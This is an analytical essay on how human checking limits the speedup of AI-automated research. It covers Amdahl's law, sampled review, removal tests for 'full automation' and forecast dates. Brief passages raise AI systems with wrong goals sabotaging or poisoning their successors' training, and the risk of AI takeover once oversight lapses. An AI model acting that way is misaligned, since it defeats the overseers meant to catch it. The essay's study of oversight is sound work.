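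In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about machines with many processors. The part of a job that the processors can't share limits how much faster the whole job can run.

Suppose a research project took one unit of time before AI did any of it. Checking the work took a share r of that time, the review share, and everything else took 1 − r. AI now does everything else s times as fast, while people check at their old pace. The project takes r + (1 − r)/s, and dividing the old time by the new gives:

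speedup = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

As AI gets faster, (1 − r)/s shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so the speedup can never exceed 1/r.

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, five of them spent on review, so that r is 5%. If AI does the other 95 days of work 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.9 days. With five days of review, the project takes 6.9 days, about 14.5 times as fast as before, and review takes up 72% of that time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the five days of review would limit the speedup to 20 times.

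| Review share | AI 10 times as fast | AI 50 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.98 | 5 |

Once agents are fast, shortening the review helps more than speeding up the agents further. In the example, doubling the agents' speed from 50 to 100 raises the total speedup from 14.5 to 16.8, while halving the review to 2.5 days raises it to 22.7.

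The 5% figure is illustrative but plausible. Kirgis and colleagues reported that grading an agent's research paper takes days. If it takes three, and a researcher would have needed sixty working days to do the same project, the review share is 5%. That share could rise as AI takes over the research, because a checker has to learn things about the experiment that a human author would already know.

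### More outputs than people can check

The formula describes a single project that can't finish until someone has reviewed it. A lab with many projects can keep its agents busy, because they can start the next project while the last one waits for review. The total hours its checkers can work then limit how fast the lab can finish projects.

At 1,000 outputs a week, the 100 people in the example lab can spend four hours on each. If the agents become ten times as productive, review time falls to 24 minutes per output, and at a million outputs a week it is about 14 seconds. Keeping to four hours would take 1,000 people at 10,000 outputs a week and 100,000 people at a million.

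If the staff insist on four hours anyway, they finish 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs that arrive each week, and the backlog grows by 9,000. After ten weeks it reaches 90,000 outputs, which would take the staff 90 weeks to clear even if the agents stopped. Something like this already happens in software. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a programmer, reports that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting for a decision. After a while, a project can't use many such changes because the surrounding code has changed. Research findings can go out of date too. For example, a way to cut training costs that the agents found for one model may not work for its successor.

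A lab in this position can slow its agents down. *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, another open-source project, which automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from people it trusts. The example lab could cap its agents at 1,000 outputs a week and keep its four-hour checks, but faster agents would then not increase its output.

It could also shorten the checks. In 24 minutes, a checker can read a report and look over the main figures, but can rarely rerun an experiment. In 14 seconds, a checker can do little more than the signers, who take ten seconds. A verdict can depend on whether the work is sound only if the checker has time to learn something about the work. Fourteen seconds may be enough to see that a formal proof has passed a proof-checking program, but then the program did the checking.

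### Checking a sample

The remaining option is to check some outputs properly and accept the others unread. Suppose the staff check a random share q. They then catch a share q × d of all the flawed outputs, where d is the catch rate, and wrongly reject a share q × f of the sound ones. Putting these into the earlier formula for the residual error rate gives:

residual error rate = e(1 − qd) / [e(1 − qd) + (1 − e)(1 − qf)]

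The table keeps the earlier rates: 10% of outputs flawed, 60% of flaws caught and 5% of sound work wrongly rejected.

| Outputs a week | Time for each if staff check all | Share they can check for four hours | Flawed outputs accepted when sampling | Residual error rate when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 hours | 100% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 24 minutes | 10% | 940 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.4 minutes | 1% | 9,940 | 9.95% |
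| 1,000,000 | 14 seconds | 0.1% | 99,940 | 9.995% |

The staff stop 60 flawed outputs a week in every row. At 10,000 outputs, they have already lost most of their effect on what the lab accepts.

Reviewing a sample of projects recovers most of the speed lost to full review. If people review a share q of projects, the average project takes qr + (1 − r)/s of its original time, where r is the review share and s is how many times as fast the agents are. If the review share is 5%, agents are 50 times as fast, and people check one project in ten, the speedup is about 42, compared with 14.5 if they check every project and 53 if they check none.

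Undetected flaws do more damage when results build on one another. Suppose a new training recipe depends on ten accepted findings whose flaws are independent. The chance that all ten are sound is about 63% with full checking and 37% with the one-in-ten sample.

But the lab can estimate how reliable its agents are by checking a sample of their work. If the staff check 1,000 outputs a week and normally reject about 105, a week with 200 rejections is a strong sign that something has gone wrong, and the lab can stop the agents and investigate. This works equally well whether the agents produce 10,000 outputs or a million, because the precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total. The sample doesn't show whether any particular unchecked output is correct.

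The lab can do better by choosing which outputs to read. Suppose the 1,000 outputs it picks from the 10,000 include half of the flawed ones. The staff then stop 300 flawed outputs instead of 60, and the residual error rate falls to 7.2%. Software developers have started to use AI to make this kind of choice. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers reported using AI to decide which changes needed their attention, and 79% used it to understand a proposed change or guide their review. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of changes was a reason for adopting AI review. The risk is that people never see the flaws the AI misses.

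### The dispute over whether the law applies

*AI 2027* assumes far larger speedups than are possible at most review shares. Its progress multipliers rise from 25-fold, once there is a superhuman AI researcher, to 250-fold and eventually 2,000-fold. By Amdahl's law, the work that doesn't speed up would have to be less than 4% of the original total for a 25-fold speedup, 0.4% for 250-fold and 0.05% for 2,000-fold. A lab with a 5% review share therefore could not reach a 25-fold speedup.

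In April 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman made this kind of objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*. He argued that some activities in AI research would benefit little from the AI systems of the next few years and would hold back the rest. In a reply to a comment headed *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, he imagined 200 activities, with AI vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and not much better at ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. Newman called this oversimplified, because an AI that chose its experiments extremely well could partly make up for slowness elsewhere.

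The main reply, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was that each of the scenario's milestones should be read as describing the AI's weakest relevant skill. On this reading, a superhuman AI researcher must beat human researchers at everything they do, so no bottleneck remains once the milestone is reached. In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's creators agreed that the analysis already allowed for bottlenecks, but stressed that the team was very uncertain.

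Another reply was that AI labor can add speed as well as copies. A company with 900 times as much AI labor could run 30 times as many copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Even if the AI were only as good as a person at Newman's last ten activities, and extra copies didn't help with them, it would still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise his limit from 100 to 3,000.

Newman accepted the point about definitions and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, since AI would have to master every activity first. He still found the very high multipliers hard to believe, though he admitted his intuition might be wrong. His remaining doubts were about how fast AI improves at messy tasks whose results are hard to verify, and whether research could speed up that much while the supply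 of computing power, data and human experts stayed roughly fixed.

Neither reply helps a lab whose checkers are human. An AI that judges research as well as a person can do it 30 times as fast, but human checkers still read at human speed. If people have to check because AI judges results badly, then on Greenblatt's reading the lab doesn't have a superhuman AI researcher yet. If AI could judge the results but the lab keeps human checkers anyway, the lab does have a superhuman researcher, and Amdahl's law still limits the lab's speed. In that case the limit comes from the lab's own policy, and the lab could remove it in a day.

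### Replacing review with something cheaper

Newman's remark about well-chosen experiments points to a weakness in the simple formula, which treats review time as fixed whatever the agents do. A lab can often use more of a plentiful input to save a scarce one. For example, the agents could run each experiment ten times, test the old recipe as carefully as the new one, and lay out the raw results so that a checker needs two hours instead of four.

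The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, production needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as in the queue, where extra outputs are useless without extra hours of checking. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated σ for software at about 0.25, much closer to zero than to 1.

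They treat software as a series of stages, from lines of code through files, bundles of changes and projects to released products. At each stage people combine the output of the previous one with fresh effort, including review. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort into the next, the next stage's output grows by:

gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

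Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one. The best fit to their data was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 43%. Multiplying the code by 50 raises output by 59%, as would an unlimited amount. The result depends heavily on σ: if σ were 1, 50 times as much code would give nearly 19 times the output.

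The estimate comes from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. The latest tools together raised the number of commits (bundles of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers also found that new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow.

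The study shows that gains shrink as work moves toward the finished product, but it doesn't isolate review as the cause. People also have to decide what to release, coordinate with colleagues and polish the result. The fit uses only early autocomplete tools and assumes the same θ and σ at every stage, and the economists describe the model as highly stylised. The model also holds people's effort at later stages fixed, although a real team could move programmers from writing to reviewing. Coding agents, which can do some of the later stages themselves, did better in the middle stages than the model predicted, which suggests that the bottleneck moves closer to the finished product as AI takes on more of the work.

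The model assumes that AI output is useful only up to a fixed multiple of the time people spend reviewing it, and that output nobody reviews contributes nothing. Checkers are therefore a necessary input by assumption. This describes the careful version of the example lab, where 4,000 hours of review yield 1,000 verdicts however much the agents produce, but not the signing version, which uses all the outputs without reading them.

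### Liang's novelty bottleneck

In a model published in March 2026, Liang makes a stronger claim than Amdahl's law, which caps the speedup of a given project. Liang argues that as long as agents need any human effort, the amount a project needs grows in proportion to its size, however capable the agents are.

The model treats a task as E separate decisions. A share ν of them is novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. People have to specify what they want, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. Each of these takes effort in proportion to E, so the total human effort H is:

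H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three c's measure the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing work. A better agent lowers them, but twice as much work still takes twice the effort. Effort stops growing with the size of the task only if ν and all three c's fall to zero.

Liang concedes that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and says the prediction most likely to be wrong is that there is no middle ground. The paper's simulations confirm only that the mathematics works as stated, so the argument depends on whether the assumptions are right.

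| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent of one another | One high-level instruction can settle many decisions, so people specify less |
| A decision is either novel or routine | The agent gets some novel decisions partly right, but effort still grows with the task |
| Checking means inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs can do the checking, and human checking may stop growing |
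| People know what they want beforehand | In exploratory work people find out as they go and are needed more; an agent with its own goals needs no instructions at all |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Fewer and fewer decisions are novel, and effort grows much more slowly than the task |

Liang thinks the last of these is the most likely way for the model to fail, and that it would require a breakthrough in how AI systems learn.

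Part of the model no longer applies to the example lab, because its agents choose their own questions, divide up the work and correct it. Verification is the only human effort left. In one of Liang's simulations, where the agent correctly infers 99% of what the person wants, human effort is 0.06 units per decision, of which verification is 0.05. Liang chose the 0.05 rather than measuring it, but the simulation shows how checking becomes nearly all of the human work once agents understand their instructions.

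Checking would take no time if people trusted an agent completely, but Liang argues that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to the work. I think that is too strong, because the number of audits doesn't have to grow with the output. As Lijo calculated, about 300 audits that find no flaws are enough to show that an error rate is below 1%, whether the agents produce a thousand outputs or a million. The lab does have to choose the sample at random and keep auditing in case the agents' behavior changes.

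Liang's argument about long chains of work is harder to answer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a process of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To keep the work between checks at least 80% reliable, a person must check it every 22 steps, or every four if each step is only 95% reliable. Better agents need less frequent checks, but a longer process still needs more of them. The argument applies when one mistake ruins everything after it and no automatic test would catch it, but later experiments can reveal errors in many research steps.

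Hiring more checkers helps less than it seems to, because people also have to coordinate. In one of Liang's examples, agents that work ten times as fast reduce the ideal team from 100 people to 18, and the project still takes 55% of its original time. These numbers also depend on the costs Liang chose.

Liang takes a more optimistic view from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that a lab can use fast agents to do a bigger project in the same time instead of finishing a fixed project sooner. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody had to judge each fix separately to know that the effort had worked, because the overall error count checked them all together. Somebody would still have to look for side effects that the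 count didn't cover.

### What companies did when the queue grew

Anthropic sees its review bottleneck as an example of Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Someone who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need a full working day to review eight times as much with the same care.

Lines of code overstate productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges. In March it polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat too high too. Its figure that Claude writes more than 80% of merged code is more reliable because it counts lines that reached production. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic believes its 80% is conservative,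 partly because other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. None of these figures shows how long reviews take or how many changes a person reads, so the claim of a bottleneck rests on the company's own account, and nobody outside can tell how severe it is.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It uses records shared by a medium-sized software company to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

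The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of changes, down from about 39%, and still approved about half of all changes without comment.

These percentages imply that the total number of commented reviews rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, so the extra reviews per person were mostly the kind that takes the least time. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the change closely and found nothing to say. But the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 over the period, so a fair number of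 reviewers probably weren't reading more closely.

Careful review didn't get faster either. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that got a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all changes fell because more changes skipped the queue. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review.

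He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers undid changes no more often than before, and AI-written changes didn't need an unusual number of follow-up fixes. The reviews the company skipped may not have been catching much, or the damage may take longer to appear than these measures allow, and the paper doesn't rule out hidden costs. The result would be less reassuring for research. People often notice faulty code because a program breaks, while a wrong finding can go unnoticed until somebody tries to build on it.

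The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and its developers weren't building AI models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public code from AI developers, covering 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, although this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The rate was lowest for people the paper calls fleet operators, who show the strongest signs of automation. Fewer than 30% of their changes were reviewed by someone else, down from about 50% in early 2024. Their changes got less review than most even before coding agents, but the gap has widened since. Public code leaves out most of what the leading companies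 do, so their private review rates could be higher or lower.

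## What happens to progress if the checkers are removed

The software company that sent less of its code to human reviewers still kept the reviewers. If an AI company dismissed its checkers and its progress barely slowed, its research hadn't depended on them. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses this idea to define full automation. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% after it fired all its technical staff. At exactly 25%, a year's progress would take 16 months. Cotra calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary", since changing it would make the milestone easier or harder to reach.

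### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra illustrates the scale with farming, where the loss from removing people is still 100%. If nobody did farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and it reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Cotra's 25% threshold lies somewhat beyond parity.

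The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farm yields would fall by 100% without people and probably by well over 90% without machines. If AI caused the whole 1.9-fold speedup that METR estimates for Anthropic since October 2025, losing that help would cut the company's progress by about 47%. Losing all AI would cut it somewhat more, because Anthropic already used AI before then. The company would reach parity only if losing its people slowed progress less than losing its AI.

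In 2026, Cotra expected that if the people were removed, even giant teams of AI agents would get stuck and research would stop within weeks. She wasn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. If they could, it would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it.

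Chess, Cotra's example of people as deadweight, is past supremacy. Computers now easily beat teams of a human and a computer unless the human defers on every move, and a human who only defers still costs money. A player who wanted to win the most games per dollar would therefore use a computer alone.

### Three groups of checkers

The 100-person lab suits this test well, because firing its staff removes only the checking.

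If the lab fired the staff who approve AI-produced research without reading it, its agents would build on the same outputs as before, so progress wouldn't slow. The lab would also save the salaries.

For staff who check carefully, the answer depends on how much damage a flawed result does. Suppose each sound result that the lab accepts adds one unit of progress. Each flawed one undoes as much progress as h sound ones add, because later experiments build on it. The careful staff let through 855 sound outputs and 40 flawed ones a week, while a lab without them would accept all 900 and all 100:

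progress with checkers = 855 − 40h

progress without checkers = 900 − 100h

| Sound results undone by one flawed result (h) | Weekly progress with checkers | Weekly progress without | Effect of firing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 835 | 850 | 2% faster |
| 0.75 | 825 | 825 | None |
| 2 | 775 | 700 | 10% slower |
| 3.7 | 707 | 530 | 25% slower |
| 5 | 655 | 400 | 39% slower |
| 9 | 495 | 0 | Progress stops |

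If a flawed result undoes five sound ones, removing the checkers cuts progress by about 40%. The research depends on them, so they count as research labor and the lab hasn't fully automated its research. If a flawed result undoes only half a sound one, the lab would do better without the checkers, because each week they wrongly reject 45 sound results and stop 60 flawed ones that would have undone only 30. The checkers and their catch rate are the same in every row.

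At h = 2, firing the staff would slow progress by 10%. They still make a real contribution, even though the lab has fully automated its research by Cotra's definition. Her threshold therefore marks the point at which the staff's combined contribution is small enough to ignore, not the point at which it reaches zero.

Now suppose flawed results are harmful (h = 5), but the lab also has an AI reviewer that would reject the same 60 flawed outputs and 45 sound ones as the staff. The staff are as careful as before, and their approval is still evidence that an output is sound. But if they left, the AI reviewer would make the same decisions, and the agents would get their answers sooner. Progress doesn't depend on these people, so they don't count as research labor.

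This holds only if the AI reviewer catches the same errors as the staff. If it also caught 60 errors a week, but independently of which ones the staff caught, the two together would catch about 84. The lab would then make 732 units of progress a week with both and 655 with the AI reviewer alone, so losing the staff would cut progress by about a tenth. A lab that knew only that its staff and its AI reviewer had equal catch rates couldn't tell whether the staff were redundant.

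### Whether AI would take over the checking

A lab that fires its checkers would presumably try to replace them with AI. In her predictions for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes firing the technical staff and trying to get AI systems to do everything. So what matters is how much progress is still lost after AI systems have tried to do the checkers' job.

AI already does some of the checking. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, observes that people who write code with AI increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. Greenblatt explored how far this goes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works. He found that when agents could write a set of tests and keep improving the program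 against it, they could do software projects that would take people months. Individual mistakes mattered little because the tests exposed them and the agents tried again.

Most AI research lacks such tests. Greenblatt notes that it usually requires either expensive experiments or good judgement about how to set up an experiment and interpret the results. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made bad choices or thought something was good when it wasn't. An AI system with that weakness would be a poor replacement for careful checkers. Greenblatt was using models from early 2026, and newer ones may judge better, but he thought judgement was improving much more slowly than the ability to work independently.

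He also expected that it would help a lot if a person spent 15 minutes every day or so giving the agents tips. The agents often made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. Noticing such a mistake is a checker's skill, although passing it on as a tip is steering. If 15 minutes were enough to catch the worst errors, a lab could lose most of its checking hours with little harm but suffer badly if it lost the last few.

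Checkers may also become easier to replace because their own skills decline. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that people who take less part in research could lose the expertise to find faults, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI to oversee AI reliably. Suppose the lab's staff once caught 60 flawed outputs a week but catch only 10 after three years away from hands-on work. If the lab fired them then, progress would barely slow and Cotra's threshold would be met, even if the agents were no better than when the staff were indispensable.

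### How long to wait for the errors

Removing the checkers makes work faster at first, because results no longer wait for review. The damage comes later, when other results turn out to depend on flawed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, so a lab may use a bad finding for months before anybody suspects it.

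The verdict can therefore depend on when somebody measures progress. Suppose the made-up lab fires its careful staff, a flawed result undoes five sound ones, and the damage appears 26 weeks after the lab accepts the result. For the first 26 weeks, the lab's only losses come from the 40 flawed outputs a week that it accepted before the firing. It gains 700 units a week instead of 655, so it appears to have passed supremacy. After that it gains only 400 a week.

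| Period since the firing | Total progress with checkers | Total progress without | Verdict by Cotra's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 17,030 | 18,200 | Supremacy: 7% faster |
| 1 year | 34,060 | 28,600 | Full automation: 16% slower |
| 2 years | 68,120 | 49,400 | Not fully automated: 27% slower |

The 26-week delay is invented, but any long delay has the same effect. A short trial would be enough only if the damage from removing people appeared quickly, as in Cotra's prediction that research would stop within weeks.

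A long trial has the opposite problem, because the lab can learn to manage without its checkers. After two years, it may have trained an AI reviewer that didn't exist when it fired them. The trial would then measure the later AI, even though the checkers might have been essential for most of those two years. Cotra's definition doesn't specify a period. A reasonable minimum would be the time the lab needs to train a new model using the unchecked findings and then do research with that model, because a bad training recipe can't do its full damage before then.

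### Measuring progress without checkers

A lab that removes its checkers also loses the people who would notice its results getting worse. If it measured progress by accepted results, firing the checkers would appear to raise output from 895 a week to 1,000, a 12% increase. Cotra avoids this problem by using benchmarks, which score the finished model. An unsound training recipe that the agents had judged sound would lead to a disappointing score.

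Benchmarks miss other kinds of damage. In their earlier paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues note that models can quickly reach the top score on a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's own tests of hacking ability. If models already score near the maximum on a benchmark, it would show no slowdown no matter which staff the company fired.

Safety research is a harder case. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that AI systems with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of their successors. A checker who found hidden sabotage in a training dataset would have done valuable research, but the next model might score just as well on a coding test without that discovery. By Cotra's test, the checker's absence would then make no difference. A lab could add measures of safety to its benchmarks, but if it had fired all its checkers, it would have to rely on AI or outsiders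 to decide whether those measures were sound.

### Substitutes for an experiment nobody will run

No leading company is likely to fire its technical staff to see whether progress continues without them. If the staff turned out to matter, the company would lose its lead, and they would already be working for competitors. Outsiders can't easily work out the answer either. Toner and colleagues say public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that much of this evidence comes from researchers with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution, and that the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures, stay private.

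People therefore use thought experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a normal AI company that has 4,000 researchers and a year to work with one that has 800 less talented researchers and a week. Both get the same total computing power. The essay's guess is that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the small one's week of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly expect progress would slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. These guesses are about researchers who do everything, so they reveal little about people who only check. The essay also notes that some work needs time to get started, so people achieve more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week. For the same reason, the results of a one-week trial without checkers can't simply be multiplied up to a year.

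A lab could instead stop reviewing a random part of its work, for example by accepting 100 of its 1,000 weekly outputs unread, chosen by lottery, and checking the other 900 as usual. After ten weeks, about 10% of the 1,000 unread outputs would be flawed, compared with about 4.5% of the checked outputs that were accepted. An audit of both groups would show what the checkers catch. The lab could also follow the accepted results for a year and record how much work it had to redo because of each flawed one, which would give an estimate of h. The lottery matters because people might otherwise skip review mostly for safe work. That may be the only reason the software company that cut back human review saw no sudden drop in quality.

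This trial would still understate the loss from removing all the checkers, because an unread result that turns out to be wrong can also mislead experiments in the checked group, which shrinks the gap between the groups. To prevent this, a lab would have to run two separate research programmes, each building its own model, and review only one. That would split its computing power, and with only two programmes, a lucky discovery in one could hide the effect of checking.

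The other reason is that the remaining checkers protect the whole lab, because if they notice the agents making a new kind of mistake, they can stop everything, including the work nobody reads. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) caution that elasticities in AI research may change as a scarce input, such as human labor, becomes a bottleneck. An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. A lab that lost 2% of its progress when it cut a tenth of its review therefore couldn't assume that cutting all of it would reduce progress by 20%.

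In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues propose randomised trials that compare teams of AI systems alone with teams of people and AI on the same research tasks. If the people in the mixed teams could only accept or reject the AI's work, any advantage would measure the value of checking. Such trials could run outside the company, but their tasks would have to be short enough for an experiment, so they would miss errors that take months to surface. Companies might also hesitate to publish the results, because a large advantage for the mixed teams would undermine the marketing of AI agents, and a large advantage for AI alone could alarm the public.

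A less disruptive test would keep the checkers working but ignore their decisions for a while. On a random set of outputs, the staff and an AI reviewer would each record a verdict, and the lab would follow the AI's. When errors came to light later, the lab could count how many the staff had flagged and the AI had missed. That count would help distinguish indispensable checkers from replaceable ones without anyone losing their job. It would leave out errors that neither noticed and that never came to light.

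### People who stay because of law or choice

Under definitions that depend on whether people take part, such as Epoch AI's top level, a lab where people spend thousands of hours a week approving work hasn't fully automated its research, even if an AI reviewer could do the job equally well. Cotra's definition allows people to remain, and at the milestone she pictures, they still set broad goals, such as finding more efficient training algorithms, for teams of thousands of agents.

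Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They note that companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. This distinction matters because governments may soon require companies to keep people involved. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with nuclear plants. If a law went further and required a human signature on every result, no lab could reach a milestone that required research without any humans, so that milestone would be useless as a warning of very fast progress.

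Such a law would also distort the removal test if someone applied the test literally. Firing the legally required signers would stop the lab's work at once, so they would look indispensable even if they had never opened a file. To measure what their judgement contributes, one has to imagine removing the requirement along with the people.

Other labs may keep people because they prefer to. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that AI built to do research with people would speed up progress and let people steer it towards good outcomes. The removal test could check the claim about speed. If that claim is right, progress would slow without these people, so they count as research labor. The claim about steering is a reason to keep people even if they slow the work down, and it applies mainly to those who help choose what to research.

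Neither approach fully captures the risk that worries people most, which is that AI progress accelerates by itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this can happen while the number of human researchers stays constant, so the same 100 checkers could remain throughout. The economists roughly estimate that AI doesn't yet contribute enough for this, although its contribution has been growing. The risk depends mainly on whether the lab would need more checkers as it sped up.

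The view that involvement matters is easier to defend when the concern is control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Cotra describes a dilemma for companies that use AI to help keep AI safe. Having people check everything slows progress, but if they stop checking, they may give AI systems the power to take over. Suppose an outside auditor can halt any training run but has never needed to. Firing the auditor wouldn't slow research, so by Cotra's test the auditor isn't research labor. But it would leave nobody outside the company able to stop a dangerous run.

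## How the counting rule moves the forecast date

Two forecasters who expect the same AI systems in the same years can still give different dates for automated research if only one of them counts checkers as research labor. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that the wording of a milestone matters more the closer it gets, so a new definition can double or triple the median time to a milestone that is only a few years away. In 2026, for example, she guessed that AI research would reach adequacy (any progress at all without people) within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a year of that.

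Those guesses put adequacy at about 2028, parity at about 2030 and supremacy at about 2031. Someone who takes "automated research" to mean supremacy expects to wait two and a half times as long as someone who takes it to mean adequacy, even if both share Cotra's view of AI. If adequacy were 20 years away, the same three-year gap would add only 15% to the wait.

Careful checkers account for only a small part of the gap. The 100-person lab would produce no research without its agents, so it is past parity. If each flawed result undoes five sound ones, firing the staff would slow the lab by 39%, more than the 25% that Cotra's removal test allows for supremacy. The lab is therefore between parity and supremacy, a period she expected to last a year at most. On her guesses, counting or ignoring people who only check moves the date by less than a year.

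### Forecasts that sound alike

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60% or better chance of "no-human-involved" AI research by the end of 2028. In Import AI, he defines this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A company could own such a system and still have 100 people approving its work. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, so one system could meet both descriptions on the same day, even though Clark's milestone sounds much harder to reach.

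Clark also doesn't require the system to be fast. He thinks that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but that the field mostly advances when people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. AI systems could do that without much creativity, though more slowly than if they had new insights. Such a system would be close to what Cotra calls adequacy, which she also expected by about 2028. The two forecasts roughly agree, although "no-human-involved" sounds like the far end of her scale and adequacy is the near end.

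Clark gives a 30% chance for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If the probability then rises evenly to 60% during 2028, it passes 50% around the end of August, five months after OpenAI's target. But OpenAI hasn't published odds of meeting its target, so the two dates aren't directly comparable.

Press reports blur the difference further. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's planned system as needing "less human input or supervision", which allows for human checkers, while TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* calls it "a fully automated AI researcher", which rules them out.

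The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now defines its milestones by which of two losses a company would prefer. An automated coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. This standard is easier to meet than replacing the whole coding staff without harm. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

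The group's forecasts moved again in November, after METR reported on Anthropic's pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50%.

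The careful version of the made-up lab would probably pass this test. Without its agents, people would have to do the work behind 1,000 outputs a week by hand, so a manager who had to give up either the agents or the checkers would fire the checkers. By the group's definition, a superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 while human checkers still made a large difference.

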